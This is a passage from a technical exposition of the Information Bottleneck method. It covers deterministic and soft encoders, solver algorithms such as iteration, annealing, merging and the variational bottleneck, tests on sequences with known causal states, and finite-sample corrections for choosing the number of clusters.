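The hard encoder performs worse by the original standard because, for a given I(X;T), the best soft encoder keeps at least as much information about Y, and usually more. The deterministic method also needs discrete codes. The entropy of a continuous T can be infinitely negative, and Strouse and Schwab point out that the best encoder then sends every input to a single value at every β. The objective therefore doesn't work if applied directly to the continuous activations of a neural network.

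Marzen (2024), in *Comment on Deterministic Information Bottleneck*, raised the more basic objection that no theorem justifies using H(T) in the way that rate-distortion theory justifies using I(X;T). I(X;T) is the lowest rate at which anyone can compress long blocks of inputs for a given loss, so biologists test whether a sensory system is close to optimal by comparing it with the theoretical curve. The deterministic curve cannot serve as that standard. Marzen accepts that the original method's soft clusters make very poor codes in practice, because storing them takes H(T) bits. She proposed encoding whole blocks of inputs instead, but left testing this to future work.

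Marzen does not object to using the method for clustering, and others use it that way. In *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026), X is the index of a data point, Y is its measured features and T is its cluster. The algorithm runs from many random starting points and keeps the solution with the most information about Y. If no two data points have the same feature distribution, S would have a separate value for each data point, so useful clusters have to come from the compression.

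### Caps, entropy limits and β

A cap counts every code equally, whereas a rare code adds little to H(T). Tan, Tegmark and Chuang, in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, found an example in English text when they grouped the 26 letters and the space so as to keep information about the next character. The letter q is rare, but a u almost always follows it. If q made up 0.1% of characters, giving it its own code would add at most 0.011 bits to H(T), which is small relative to the gain in prediction. Under a cap, a code for q counts as much as a code for all the vowels, so q usually shares a code with other characters.

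Tan and colleagues also compared two ways of limiting H(T). One puts a weight on it, as Strouse and Schwab do with β, and the other sets a strict limit and finds the hard encoder that keeps the most information about Y. The two can give different answers. If we plot every hard encoder by its H(T) and I(T;Y), each β corresponds to a straight line of slope 1/β, and the best encoder for that β is the first one the line touches as it moves down from above. No β selects an encoder that lies below the line between two others, even if it is the best one available for its entropy. This does not happen in the original problem with soft encoders, because a random mixture of two encoders reaches every point on the line between them.

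Even in the six-input example, a cap on H(T) can favor a hard encoder that no β selects. If H(T) can be at most 1.5 bits, S is too large, and merging two of its cells keeps 0.256 bits about Y. A better hard encoder puts x₁ and x₂ in one code, x₃, x₄ and x₅ in another, and x₆ in a third. It has an entropy of 1.459 bits and keeps 0.291 bits about Y. But it separates x₅ from x₆, which give identical predictions, so it is not a coarser version of S, and someone looking for S is better off missing it.

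The table shows when each kind of limit gives exactly S in the example.

| Limit | When the result is exactly S |
|---|---|
| β in the original objective, at least three codes | Only in the limit of large β |
| β in the original objective, two codes | Never |
| β in the deterministic objective, at least three codes | Every β above about 6.8 |
| Cap alone, maximising I(T;Y) | Three codes; with more, encoders that split cells tie with S |
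| Limit on H(T), hard encoders only | Limits from 1.585 to 1.918 bits; above that, encoders that split cells tie with S |

In other problems, the solutions that β misses are valuable. To count them, Tan and colleagues reduced the alphabet to ten groups of characters and checked all 115,975 ways of merging the groups. They found 94 encoders that no other encoder beat on both entropy and prediction. The standard iterative algorithm, run over values of β, found nine of these, and clustering by the distances between predictions found at most ten.

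Their algorithm, Pareto Mapper, starts with each input in its own group and tries merging each pair of groups. It keeps an encoder unless another found so far beats it on both measures. The encoders it keeps form a frontier, and the search continues from encoders on or near it. In its fastest setting, it found 88 of the 94, and a slightly wider search found them all.

Encoders that stand out from their neighbours on this frontier can indicate natural groupings. For English, prominent encoders separated the space from the letters, and the vowels from most of the consonants. A β sweep can miss such groupings even when the frontier has no dent. In another test, X was a pair of elements from a 16-element mathematical group, and Y was their product. The groupings that match the group's structure lie on a straight line, where all of the encoder's entropy is information about Y. They all tie at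 one value of β, much as merged classes do when the input fully determines the label, so the sweep does not single any of them out.

Pareto Mapper is practical only for about 50 inputs or fewer, because its running time grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of inputs. Its results also depend on the data having clear groups. Tan and colleagues used it to group the colours of objects in photographs by how well they identify the object, but the frontier had few prominent points and they called the results inconclusive. This is partly because the objective ignores how similar the inputs themselves are, so it is as likely to merge two distant hues as two neighbouring ones.

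## How solutions are computed, and how the algorithm changes the result

Searching through groupings, as Pareto Mapper does, is practical only for small problems. Most solvers instead repeatedly apply equations that every optimal encoder satisfies until the encoder stops changing. The final encoder may not be the best one for the chosen β, so a result can differ from the minimal sufficient statistic S for reasons unrelated to β or the number of codes.

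### The self-consistent equations

The information about Y that an encoder loses is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t)). Minimising I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) is therefore the same as minimising

F = I(X;T) + β E[D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))],

because the two differ only by the constant β I(X;Y). All quantities here are in nats.

The code frequencies p(t) and the predictions p(y|t) both follow from the encoder. Suppose, though, that a solver could choose them freely, as q(t) and q(y|t). Then

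F = Σ p(x) p(t|x) [ln(p(t|x)/q(t)) + β D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t))].

A wrong choice can only increase F. Wrong frequencies add D(p(t)‖q(t)), and wrong predictions add β times the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)). The best choices are the true values,

p(t) = Σ p(x) p(t|x) and p(y|t) = Σ p(y|x) p(x|t), summed over x.

With q(t) and q(y|t) held fixed, each input poses a separate problem. Its part of F is D(p(t|x)‖w(t)/Z(x)) − ln Z(x), where w(t) = q(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖q(y|t))] and Z(x) is the sum of w(t) over the codes. The divergence is zero when

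p(t|x) = p(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))] / Z(x),

which is the formula used earlier to show that encoders stay soft at finite β.

Tishby and colleagues derived these three equations and proposed applying them in turn. No step can increase F, and F cannot be negative, so its value must converge.

### One pass on the six-input example

In an example with β = 10 and three codes, the solver starts with a poor hard encoder that puts x₁, x₂ and x₃ in code 1, x₄ in code 2, and x₅ and x₆ in code 3. The table shows one pass.

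| | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency at the start | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Prediction that Y = 1 at the start | 0.767 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| New assignment of x₁ and x₂ | 98.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| New assignment of x₃ and x₄ | 35.7% | 63.5% | 0.8% |
| New assignment of x₅ and x₆ | 0.0% | 1.2% | 98.7% |
| New frequency | 0.447 | 0.221 | 0.332 |
| New prediction that Y = 1 | 0.793 | 0.502 | 0.103 |

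For x₃, the divergence from code 1 is 0.167 nats and the divergence from code 2 is zero. The weights are 0.5 × exp(−1.67) ≈ 0.094 for code 1 and 0.167 for code 2. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three, including the small weight of code 3, gives the percentages in the table. The inputs x₃ and x₄ started in different codes but now have identical assignments, as the formula requires.

The original objective falls from −1.39 to −1.79 bits in this pass. The share of the middle cell that goes to code 1 drops from 36% to 20% on the second pass and to 7% on the third. The predictions settle near 0.897, 0.5 and 0.103, and the objective near −1.99.

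### Starting points that fail

If the solver instead starts with x₁, x₃ and x₅ in one code and x₂, x₄ and x₆ in the other, both codes predict 0.5. Every input is then equally far from both codes, so after one pass the encoder assigns every input at random. The representation has collapsed, even though S is far better at this β. This constant encoder satisfies all three equations at every β, so the iteration stays there unless something disturbs it. At β = 10 a small disturbance would grow about fourfold per pass, so a slightly uneven start avoids the problem.

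From a different start, the solver gets stuck, and small perturbations do not free it. Suppose x₁ starts in code 1, x₂ in code 2 and the other four inputs in code 3. Codes 1 and 2 make the same prediction, and the iteration never separates them. The solver has enough codes to represent S, but it uses two of them for the first cell, so the middle and last cells stay merged and the objective ends at about −1.65.

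This can happen because, as Tishby and colleagues pointed out, F is convex in each of its three arguments separately but not in all of them together. Convergence therefore does not imply that the solution is unique or the best.

The difficulty comes from having few codes whose predictions move. If every possible prediction had its own code, fixed in place, F would be convex in the encoder and the iteration would have no inferior local minimum. This is the classical rate-distortion problem, and Agmon uses this equivalence to study the bottleneck. It also gives a test of any solution. Imagine adding a very rare code that predicts r. In one pass its frequency is multiplied by

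Σ p(x) exp[−β D(p(y|x)‖r)] / Z(x).

If this factor is at most 1 for every r, no additional code would help and the solution is globally optimal. In the dead end above, the factor is about 1.6 for a code that predicts Y = 1 with probability 0.1, so the solution is not optimal. When Y has two values, checking r from 0 to 1 takes almost no time. Another way to avoid the dead ends is to give the solver a hundred codes with fixed, evenly spaced predictions and let it adjust only the encoder and the frequencies.

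When codes can move, it makes sense to start with more of them than the expected number of cells, because this raises the chance that some code begins near each cell. The extra codes usually end up as duplicates. Benger and colleagues proved that tracing the whole information curve may require one more code than there are inputs.

### Raising β and splitting codes

Annealing avoids dependence on a random start. The solver begins at a small β, where one code is enough, and raises β in steps. At each step it copies every code, moves the copies slightly apart and runs the iteration. The copies of a code merge again if β is below that code's splitting threshold and separate if it is above.

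Annealing can fail if the number of codes is fixed, because the solver then follows a curve that is suboptimal beyond some critical β, as Slonim and Tishby (1999) noted in *Agglomerative Information Bottleneck*. Splitting can also miss a code whose probability grows from zero, like the one for the middle cell in the six-input example. In that example, an annealing solver lags behind the optimum between β ≈ 4.3 and β ≈ 4.6. Agmon argues that most transitions in practice involve codes of this kind, because two codes would rarely have the same prediction at the same β.

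The slowdown near transitions that *The Dual Information Bottleneck* describes also affects annealing. A solver that stops after a fixed number of passes, or when the changes become small, may therefore report a transition at too large a β.

At some transitions, the best solution jumps to a quite different one. An annealing solver tends to keep the solution it already has, even when the other has become better. Sweeping the trade-off parameter both upward and downward reveals this, because the two runs give different solutions near the jump.

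### Starting with many codes and merging

Slonim and Tishby took the opposite route. Their algorithm gives every input its own code and repeatedly merges the two codes whose merger loses the least information about Y. The loss is

[p(t) + p(t′)] × J,

where J is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average divergence of the two predictions from their weighted mixture. It is zero exactly when the predictions are equal, and Armstrong points out that such a merger is then an exact reduction to a sufficient statistic.

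In the six-input example, the first three mergers lose no information and produce S, and the fourth loses 0.098 bits. With the true distribution, one can therefore find S without choosing β, by stopping before the first merger that loses information. When the probabilities are estimated, no loss is exactly zero, so the user has to decide where to stop. On documents from two internet newsgroups, Slonim and Tishby reduced the number of values by three orders of magnitude and lost only 10% of the information about the category.

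When it compresses further than S, this algorithm can make mistakes because it never undoes a merger. Consider four equally likely inputs for which the probability that Y = 1 is 0.2, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.8. The algorithm first merges the middle two, since that loses the least information about Y. To reach two codes, it must then add one of the outer inputs to that pair, which keeps 0.091 bits about Y. Grouping the two low-probability inputs together and the two high-probability inputs together would keep 0.113 bits.

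A sequential version by Slonim, Friedman and Tishby (2002) corrects such errors. It keeps the number of codes fixed, removes one input at a time from its code, and reassigns it to the code that gives the smallest loss. Starting from the poor grouping above, it moves the misplaced input and finds the better grouping. It can still stop at a local optimum, so users normally run it from several random starts. The open-source Python package *sequential Information Bottleneck (sIB)* uses it to group about 18,800 newsgroup documents into 20 clusters.

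### Tracking one solution as β changes

Between transitions, an optimal solution changes smoothly with β, so the problem doesn't need to be solved again at each value. Agmon differentiates the self-consistent equations with respect to β, which gives linear equations for how fast the predictions and frequencies change. The algorithm uses these rates to take a small step, then runs one ordinary pass. This pass restores the link between predictions and encoder and makes the error shrink roughly with the square of the step size.

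The algorithm starts from a known optimum at large β and gradually decreases β. As a transition approaches, the predictions of two codes converge or the frequency of one code shrinks to zero. When the gap between predictions or the frequency falls below a threshold, the algorithm merges the two codes or deletes the one, then runs the iteration to regain accuracy. When β increases instead, a solver can detect that a code is about to split because the code becomes unstable, but nothing in the current solution shows where a new code will grow from zero frequency.

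Agmon tested this on a binary label that flips with probability 0.3, where the two codes merge at β = 6.25. With 20 or 100 steps, the algorithm passed the transition and kept two codes for too long. With 1,200 steps, it came so close to the transition that the computed rates of change became about five orders of magnitude larger than at the start, and a special rule had to merge the fastest-moving codes. The computed information curve was almost exact in every case, because a solution assigned to a slightly wrong β still lies near the true curve. The method is therefore better for drawing the curve than for locating transitions, unless the steps near them are checked separately.

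Agmon also argues that the number of codes with different predictions never falls as β increases. The argument relies on the claim that this number never falls as the allowed I(X;T) grows. The Hamming channel of Benger and colleagues contradicts that claim, because its optimum needs an extra code when T may keep less information. All the solutions with the extra code occur at a single β, so the example doesn't refute the statement about β, but Agmon's argument for it fails. The algorithm is designed for gradual transitions, and Agmon left the handling of jumps to later work.

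### Solving a smaller problem

All these methods need less computation if a sufficient statistic S is already known. Since an optimal encoder depends on X only through S, a solver can replace the table of inputs with a table of cells. With K cells and M values of Y, Armstrong estimates that one pass takes about K²M operations, regardless of the number of inputs. Building the table requires reading through the data once.

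In Nikolaou's task, an encoder with five codes has about 2.6 million entries if it lists every input and 20 if it lists the four cells. Replacing the inputs with any sufficient statistic, minimal or not, gives the same information curve.

The smaller problem is still not convex, and the reduction does not help find a sufficient statistic. The reduction is most useful for studying smaller values of β, where the solution merges cells. At large β the solution is S, which the user may already have.

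### The variational bottleneck

None of this works for photographs, because no table of p(y|x) exists for them. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the three equations with neural networks trained by gradient descent. For each input, an encoder network p(t|x) outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian, from which T is drawn. A decoder network q(y|t) predicts Y from T. A fixed distribution r(t), the *prior*, replaces the code frequencies.

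Two inequalities connect this to the original objective. The decoder's average error, measured as −ln q(y|t), satisfies

E[−ln q(y|t)] = H(Y|T) + E[D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t))] ≥ H(Y|T),

so a small error guarantees a large I(T;Y). For compression,

E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))] = I(X;T) + D(p(t)‖r(t)) ≥ I(X;T).

Alemi and colleagues put their weight on compression. In the convention used here, their network minimises

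L = E[−ln q(y|t)] + (1/β) E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))].

Apart from a constant, βL is the original objective plus D(p(t)‖r(t)) and β times the decoder's mismatch. The two added terms are the penalties for wrong frequencies and wrong predictions from the derivation of the iteration. The iteration removes them at every pass, but some of the penalty usually remains in the network because its prior is fixed and its decoder has limited flexibility.

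The prior is normally a standard Gaussian in every dimension of T. A representation equivalent to S would form separate clusters, whose mixture is not Gaussian, so the penalty on it would exceed its actual I(X;T). With two equally common classes that the input fully determines, an encoder that places them k standard deviations either side of zero has a penalty of at least ½ log₂(1 + k²) bits. At β = 10 the best k is about 2.6, which gives a penalty of about 1.5 bits, although T carries less than 1 bit of information about X. The classes then overlap enough that the decoder mislabels about 0.4% of the inputs. Optimizing the exact objective would recover the label without errors at any β above 1.

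The decoder affects where the clusters go. Alemi and colleagues mostly used a linear decoder, which can represent the predictions only if their log-odds vary linearly across T. For a binary Y, one dimension is enough, since the encoder can place each cell according to the log-odds of its prediction. Ten classes may need up to nine dimensions, and accuracy on handwritten digits was worse with two dimensions than with 256.

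Limiting the number of dimensions does not cap the number of codes, because a single real number could distinguish any number of cells if the noise were small enough. The noise limits T, and training adjusts its size in response to β. The activity need not fall into a countable set of values, so counting codes requires grouping the values of T by their predictions.

On the digits, the network with 256 dimensions had an error rate of 1.13% at β = 1,000, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network of the same kind. Errors rose sharply once β fell below about 100. The best results came when the compression term was between 10 and 100 bits, although identifying one of ten equally common digits takes only 3.3 bits. Some of the excess may arise because the prior makes the term overestimate the information kept, but the most accurate networks' representations were probably far from minimal.

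Later versions change parts of the approximation. *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) keeps the Gaussian encoder and prior but adds a reward for uncertain predictions, equal to the entropy of the decoder's output up to a maximum of H(Y). This reward may help accuracy, but it distorts the predictions. For a cell where Y = 1 with probability 0.9, the prediction that minimises the error minus the reward is about 0.71, so the decoder's outputs no longer identify the cell's true distribution.

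Networks are also sensitive to how the inputs are measured, whereas the exact solution stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling of X. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) describes the deep copula bottleneck, which reduces this sensitivity by converting each input variable to its rank and then to a Gaussian scale.

### Collapse from the objective and collapse from training

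A network that ignores its input may be giving the right answer. Below the collapse threshold a constant is optimal, and neither longer training nor a better optimiser will change that. The variational loss can also prefer a constant at some values of β where the exact objective would not, because a constant pays no extra charge for the prior. A constant representation scores L = H(Y), so an informative encoder wins only if

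(1/β) E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))] < H(Y) − E[−ln q(y|t)].

With ten equally common classes, H(Y) ≈ 2.30 nats. An encoder with a prediction error of 0.05 nats and a compression term of 20 nats then beats a constant encoder only if β exceeds about 8.9, even though the exact threshold is 1 when the input determines the label.

Training can also cause posterior collapse even when a better encoder exists. At the start, the decoder has not learned to use T, so information in T barely improves the predictions, while the compression term immediately pushes the encoder toward the prior. Once T contains only noise and the decoder's output does not depend on it, neither network has a gradient that would change this. Armstrong mentions posterior collapse as a recognised weakness of the variational method.

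Wu and Fischer explain why networks may also escape late. A solution stops being a local minimum when some small change to the encoder improves the objective. A network can make only the changes that its parameters allow, so its threshold is at least as high as that of an unrestricted encoder.

One can tell the two kinds of collapse apart by training at a large β, where the network learns easily, and then gradually lowering β to the target. If the loss at the target is below H(Y), the loss of a constant representation, then a constant is not optimal and training caused the earlier collapse. If the loss is above H(Y), a constant is better than the encoder that training found, although another encoder might still beat both.

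### Checking a solution

Any solver is worth running from several starting points, keeping the solution with the lowest objective. If the runs end at different objective values, at least some stopped too early or at a local optimum. Even if the values match, all the runs may have failed in the same way, so for small problems the growth test on new codes is more informative.

The next step is to merge codes with equal predictions and check whether I(X;T) falls. If it does, the encoder was splitting cells. Agmon's algorithm merges codes whose predicted probabilities all differ by less than 0.01, then runs the iteration again to correct the small error from merging codes that are only nearly equal.

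Comparing I(T;Y) with I(X;Y) tests whether T is sufficient. The best encoder loses at most H(S)/β bits of information about Y, so a larger loss means the solver has failed or has too few codes. The test becomes stricter as β grows. In the six-input example, the solution where the solver gets stuck loses 0.098 bits, which is within the limit of 0.16 at β = 10 but far above the limit of 0.016 at β = 100.

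For a network, I(X;Y) is unknown, but a separate classifier trained without compression gives an estimate. If the variational network predicts noticeably worse than this classifier, one can freeze its encoder and train a larger decoder on T. If the larger decoder predicts better, the original decoder was too weak. Otherwise, the encoder has probably discarded the missing information about Y. Matching the classifier doesn't show that T is minimal, since a full copy of X would match it too.

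## Recovery tests with known answers, and over-splitting from limited data

A solver's output can pass every check and still be wrong, because real data provide only an estimate of the joint distribution of X and Y. To separate solver errors from estimation errors, researchers use artificial problems whose minimal sufficient statistic S they can work out beforehand. The solver recovers S when given the exact distribution, but tends to split the cells of S when given only a sample, because chance differences between inputs look like real ones.

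### Sequences with known causal states

Still and colleagues tested the method on four sequences of 0s and 1s. X was the last three symbols and Y was the next two. They gave the solver the exact probabilities and used annealing to reach large β. The table shows the results, with information in bits.

| Process | Possible histories | H(X) | I(X;Y) | Codes found | H(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period-4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
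| Golden Mean | 5 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.92 |
| Even | 7 | 2.58 | 0.29 | 3 | 1.46 |
| Random-random-XOR | 8 | 2.92 | 0.23 | 8 | 2.92 |

The period-4 sequence repeats 0011 forever. Three symbols reveal the position in the cycle, so each of the four histories has a different future and S is equivalent to X. Before reaching four codes, the solver passed through a solution with two, which kept 1 bit about the past and 1 bit about the future. One code covered the histories followed by 00 or 11, and the other covered those followed by 01 or 10. The other two ways of pairing the histories give the same objective value.

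The Golden Mean process is the two-state sequence used earlier to introduce causal states, with 0 and 1 swapped, so it never produces two 0s in a row. Only the last symbol affects the future, so the five histories fall into two groups, one containing 010 and 110 and the other containing 011, 101 and 111. The solver found these two groups with the correct predictions for each. The groups hold 0.92 of the 2.25 bits in the history, so the method discarded 59% of the information about the past without losing any about the future.

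In the Even process, 1s come in blocks of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After the first 1 of a pair, it must be 1. The process therefore has two states, "between pairs" and "inside a pair", with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 and an entropy of 0.92 bits. The solver nevertheless found three codes. Still and colleagues report their entropy as 1.48 bits, though the exact value is 1.46.

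The third code is correct for histories of length three. Any history that contains a 0 determines the state, because one can count the 1s since the last 0. The history 111 doesn't, since its first 1 could have started a pair or finished one. Its prediction is a mixture of the other two cells' predictions, so it needs its own cell, which has probability 1/3. Still and colleagues call such a state transient. The full theory has two transient states, for runs of 1s of odd and even length, but only one can appear with histories of length three. The probability of seeing only 1s halves with every two further symbols, so as histories get longer, the probability of the transient states goes to zero and only the two recurrent states remain.

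The short window also misses most of the predictable information. The number of 1s before the next 0 is even when the process is between pairs and odd when it is inside one, so a long enough future reveals the state just as a long enough past does. The past and the future therefore share 0.92 bits, but the windows of three and two symbols captured only 0.29. *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction* points out that clustering histories of fixed length can fail even for sequences from a simple machine with a few hidden states, because no finite window contains all the dependence on the past. Longer windows help, but the number of histories typically grows exponentially with length. The paper recommends finding the causal states first and then compressing them.

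In the random-random-XOR process, two symbols are random and the third is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. Then the pattern repeats. The full process has 36 causal states, of which five are recurrent. Within a window of three symbols, each of the eight histories gives a different prediction, so the right answer is again T = X, and the solver found it. (Still and colleagues print the entropy of the history as 2.981 bits, but the exact value is 2.918, so two digits were probably swapped.)

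Here any compression loses some predictive information, but sometimes only a little. A solution with four codes kept half the predictive information with a third of the information about the past. Four hard codes of equal probability would carry 2 bits about the past, about twice as much as this solution, so its assignments must be quite soft. To keep 90% of the predictive information, the representation needs about 70% of the full size.

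### Where compression starts to cost prediction

A more recent test, from Huang (2026), *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model*, deliberately includes redundancy. The paper is about networks that learn by predicting their own representations of future data. The test uses a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the next symbol depends on the last two. The probability that it is 1 is 0.10 after 00, 0.90 after 01, 0.80 after 10 and 0.20 after 11. These four probabilities differ, so S is the last pair of symbols. Huang gave the encoder the last three symbols, which have eight possible combinations, so the oldest symbol is redundant.

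The process is small enough that all the quantities can be computed exactly. The table gives them in nats, and H(Y|T) is the error of the best possible forecast.

| Representation | Codes | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | H(Y\|T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last three symbols | 8 | 1.736 | 0.281 | 0.398 |
| Last two symbols | 4 | 1.338 | 0.281 | 0.398 |
| Best grouping into two codes | 2 | 0.669 | 0.271 | 0.407 |
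| Last symbol only | 2 | 0.679 | 0.019 | 0.659 |

Dropping the oldest symbol removes 0.398 nats from the representation and loses no predictive information. Dropping the next one as well loses 93% of the predictive information. With two codes, it is better to record whether the last two symbols are equal, which keeps almost all of it. This groups 0.10 with 0.20 and 0.80 with 0.90.

Huang scored all 4,140 ways of grouping the eight histories at 14 settings of the trade-off to find the best encoder at each. Huang puts the weight on compression, so small values there correspond to large β here. At every finite β tested from 2,000 down to about 71, the best encoder was the four-code one that groups histories by their last two symbols. The two-code grouping was best from β ≈ 67 down to β ≈ 3.3, and a constant encoder was best at β = 1. With no compression term, several groupings tied, as the theory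 predicts, and Huang reports the four-code one only because a tie-breaking rule selects it.

In the table, moving from four codes to two removes 0.669 nats of information about X and 0.0096 nats about Y, so compression begins to reduce predictive information when β falls to about 69. A three-code encoder is best between about β = 69.2 and 69.5, a range too narrow to show up at the tested values.

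These thresholds apply to hard encoders. In the original problem with soft encoders, the formula for splitting gives β ≈ 51 for both the pair 0.10 and 0.20 and the pair 0.80 and 0.90. A soft encoder therefore begins to separate all four cells at a slightly lower β, but it only approaches S as β grows.

Huang also trained a soft encoder by gradient descent, starting near T = X and strengthening compression in stages. Each stage starts from the previous solution, so the encoder's path can differ from the exact optimum. The exhaustive search is therefore stronger evidence that the objective selects S. It covers only one small process, but the agreement is exact.

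### Why a sample splits the cells

All of these tests used true probabilities. Now suppose that someone observes each input of the six-input example 100 times and records how often Y = 1. The fractions might be

0.91, 0.87, 0.52, 0.47, 0.09, 0.12.

All six estimates differ, so the minimal sufficient statistic of this estimated distribution has six cells and is equivalent to X. Two inputs with a true probability of 0.9 give the same count in only about 9% of samples, and all three pairs tie in about one sample in 2,000. With 10,000 observations of each input, the estimates would be closer together, but all three pairs would tie in only about one sample in 2 million. More data therefore doesn't make the sample's exact minimal sufficient statistic equal to S.

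When the distribution is estimated from data, Armstrong's result that an optimal encoder never separates inputs within a cell still holds, but it applies to the cells of the estimated distribution. Armstrong describes the theorem as a result about the true distribution, and notes that estimating the statistic from data also introduces sampling error.

Whether the solver shows the false distinctions depends on β. In this sample, three codes are enough for β between about 4 and about 245. The code for the first two inputs then splits, because the difference between 0.91 and 0.87 is now large enough to separate them. The other two codes split at around 400 and 420. Increasing β brings the encoder closer to S when the distribution is exact, but here it brings the encoder closer to X.

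The size of β at which this starts can be estimated in advance. Take a cell with G inputs and n observations in total, and suppose that Y has two values. Chance differences between the inputs produce a squared maximal correlation of about (G − 1)/n on average. False splits therefore begin at a β of roughly

n/(G − 1),

which is 200 for two inputs with 100 observations each. The exact value varies from sample to sample.

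A real distinction is recoverable only if it appears at a clearly smaller β than this. In the six-input example, the two values, 4 and 200, are far apart. In the earlier example with probabilities 0.90, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.10, the real split between 0.90 and 0.88 comes at β ≈ 980. It takes about 1,000 observations of that pair just for the real difference to be as large as the typical chance difference.

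When each input occurs only once, the statistic of the sample is the list of recorded labels. It can merge inputs that have different predictions, and it can also separate inputs that have the same prediction.

### Correcting the information estimate

Splitting cells also makes a representation look more informative than it is. Consider a code with n observations. Let p be the true distribution of Y given this code, with K possible values, and let p̂ be the observed frequencies. Then

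−Σ p̂ ln p̂ = −Σ p̂ ln p − D(p̂‖p).

The first term on the right equals the true entropy on average. The divergence averages about (K − 1)/(2n) nats, so the estimated entropy is too low by that amount. The code contains a fraction n/M of all M observations, so it lowers the estimate of H(Y|T) by about (K − 1)/(2M), whatever n is. With N codes, the estimate of I(T;Y) is therefore too high by about N(K − 1)/(2M) nats, apart from a term that does not depend on the number of codes.

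Still and colleagues subtract this error, in bits, before they choose the number of codes:

(kᴸ − 1)N / (2M ln 2).

Here k is the number of symbols in the alphabet and L is the length of the future, so kᴸ is the number of possible futures. N is the number of codes and M is the number of observations. The chosen N is the one with the highest corrected information.

They tested this on samples of only 100 symbols from the Golden Mean and Even processes. Each observation is a window of five symbols, three past and two future, so 100 symbols give M = 96. There are four possible futures. For two codes the correction is

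3 × 2 / (2 × 96 × 0.693) ≈ 0.045 bits,

and each additional code must add more than 0.0225 bits to be worth having.

The uncorrected information is highest when every history has its own code, but the corrected information peaked at two codes for the Golden Mean process and three for the Even process, the same numbers as with exact probabilities. The estimated entropy of the codes was 0.938 bits for the Golden Mean process (true value 0.918) and 1.303 bits for the Even process (1.46 for the three exact cells). The codes' predictions were close to the true ones for the Golden Mean process and more scattered for the Even process, where they were still closer to the truth than the raw frequencies for single histories.

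The correction removes the average error but not the variation around it. In the sample of 600 observations above, it subtracts 0.0012 bits per code. Splitting 0.91 from 0.87 would add 0.0010 bits, so the correction rejects the split and keeps three codes. But with a binary Y and two inputs in a cell, a false split gains more than the correction subtracts whenever the two estimates differ by more than one standard deviation, which happens about 32% of the time at any sample size. With three such cells, at least one false split would pass in about two samples out of three. False splits are more likely in cells with many inputs, because the solver can choose the most favourable of many possible splits.

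This problem probably did not arise for the sequences because the correction overstates the error there. It is calculated for four possible futures, but in the Golden Mean process only two are possible after a 0 and three after a 1. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing among models, multiplies the same penalty by ln M. In the 600-observation example, that would reduce the chance of a false split from 32% to about 1% per cell, but more weak distinctions would be missed.

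### Counting clusters

The correction comes from earlier work on clustering by Still and Bialek (2004). In *How many clusters?*, they pointed out that the Information Bottleneck by itself gives no best number of clusters. More clusters always keep more of the relevant information, so the user decides when to stop. With a finite sample, however, additional clusters eventually describe only noise. They aimed to find the largest number of clusters the data can support, which may be smaller than the true number.

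For soft clusters, the same reasoning gives a largest useful β. The corrected information peaks where the gain from one more bit about X equals the growth of the sampling error. In the convention used here, this is at

β* = 2M / (γ 2^I(X;T)),

where γ lies between 1 and the number of values of Y. For 600 observations of the six-input example, I(X;T) is about 1.585 bits near the optimum, so β* is between 200 and 400. That agrees with the range in which false splits appeared in the sample above.

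Still and Bialek's main test had 50 objects. The measurements of each object came from one of five normal distributions, all centred on zero but with different spreads. They sorted the measurements into 100 bins to estimate each object's distribution. The uncorrected information kept rising as they allowed more clusters. With 200 to 5,000 measurements per object, the corrected information peaked at five clusters in every run. With 100 per object, or one per bin on average, it peaked at four.

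They then used distributions with equal spreads and different centres, and varied both the distance between centres and the amount of data. For five groups, 2,000 measurements per object were enough to find all five, even with centres only 0.2 standard deviations apart. When the groups overlapped strongly and data were scarce, the method always chose too few clusters. It also found a single cluster when there was only one, which many methods fail to do.

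This cautious behaviour is the opposite of over-splitting. One likely reason is that the correction counts all 100 bins, while a narrow distribution puts almost no measurements in the outer ones. The penalty per cluster is then larger than the real error, which protects against over-splitting. That protection is missing when the target has few values, all of them common.

In another experiment the data had no obvious groups. The points formed a noisy ring, with X the horizontal position in 50 bins and Y the vertical position. The chosen number of clusters grew roughly as M to the power 2/3 up to a few thousand points, then levelled off at about 25. Still and Bialek explain this number by symmetry, since positions equally far to the left and right of the centre have the same distribution of heights, and the 50 bins therefore form 25 pairs. These pairs are the cells of S, which the method could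 resolve only once it had enough data.

### Guarantees that depend on the number of codes

The correction is an approximation for large samples. Shamir and colleagues proved bounds that hold for any sample size. For an encoder chosen before seeing the data, with |T| codes and m observations, the estimate of I(T;Y) differs from the true value by at most

(3|T| + 2) ln m √(ln(4/δ)) / √(2m) + [(|Y| + 1)(|T| + 1) − 4]/m

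nats, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of inputs does not appear, so the bound applies even if X has infinitely many values. The number of values of Y matters little, because it enters only through the second term, which shrinks faster. The error is therefore roughly proportional to the number of codes.

The guarantee is weak in practice. With three codes, two values of Y and 95% confidence, a million observations give a bound of about 0.32 bits, nearly as large as the 0.354 bits available in the six-input example. With a hundred million, the bound is 0.043 bits. The typical error is far smaller, because the bound must cover the worst possible distribution.

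A solver normally chooses the encoder using the same sample, which makes the estimate more optimistic. Shamir and colleagues have a second bound that holds for all encoders at once. Its main term is proportional to

√(|T| |X|) ln m / √m,

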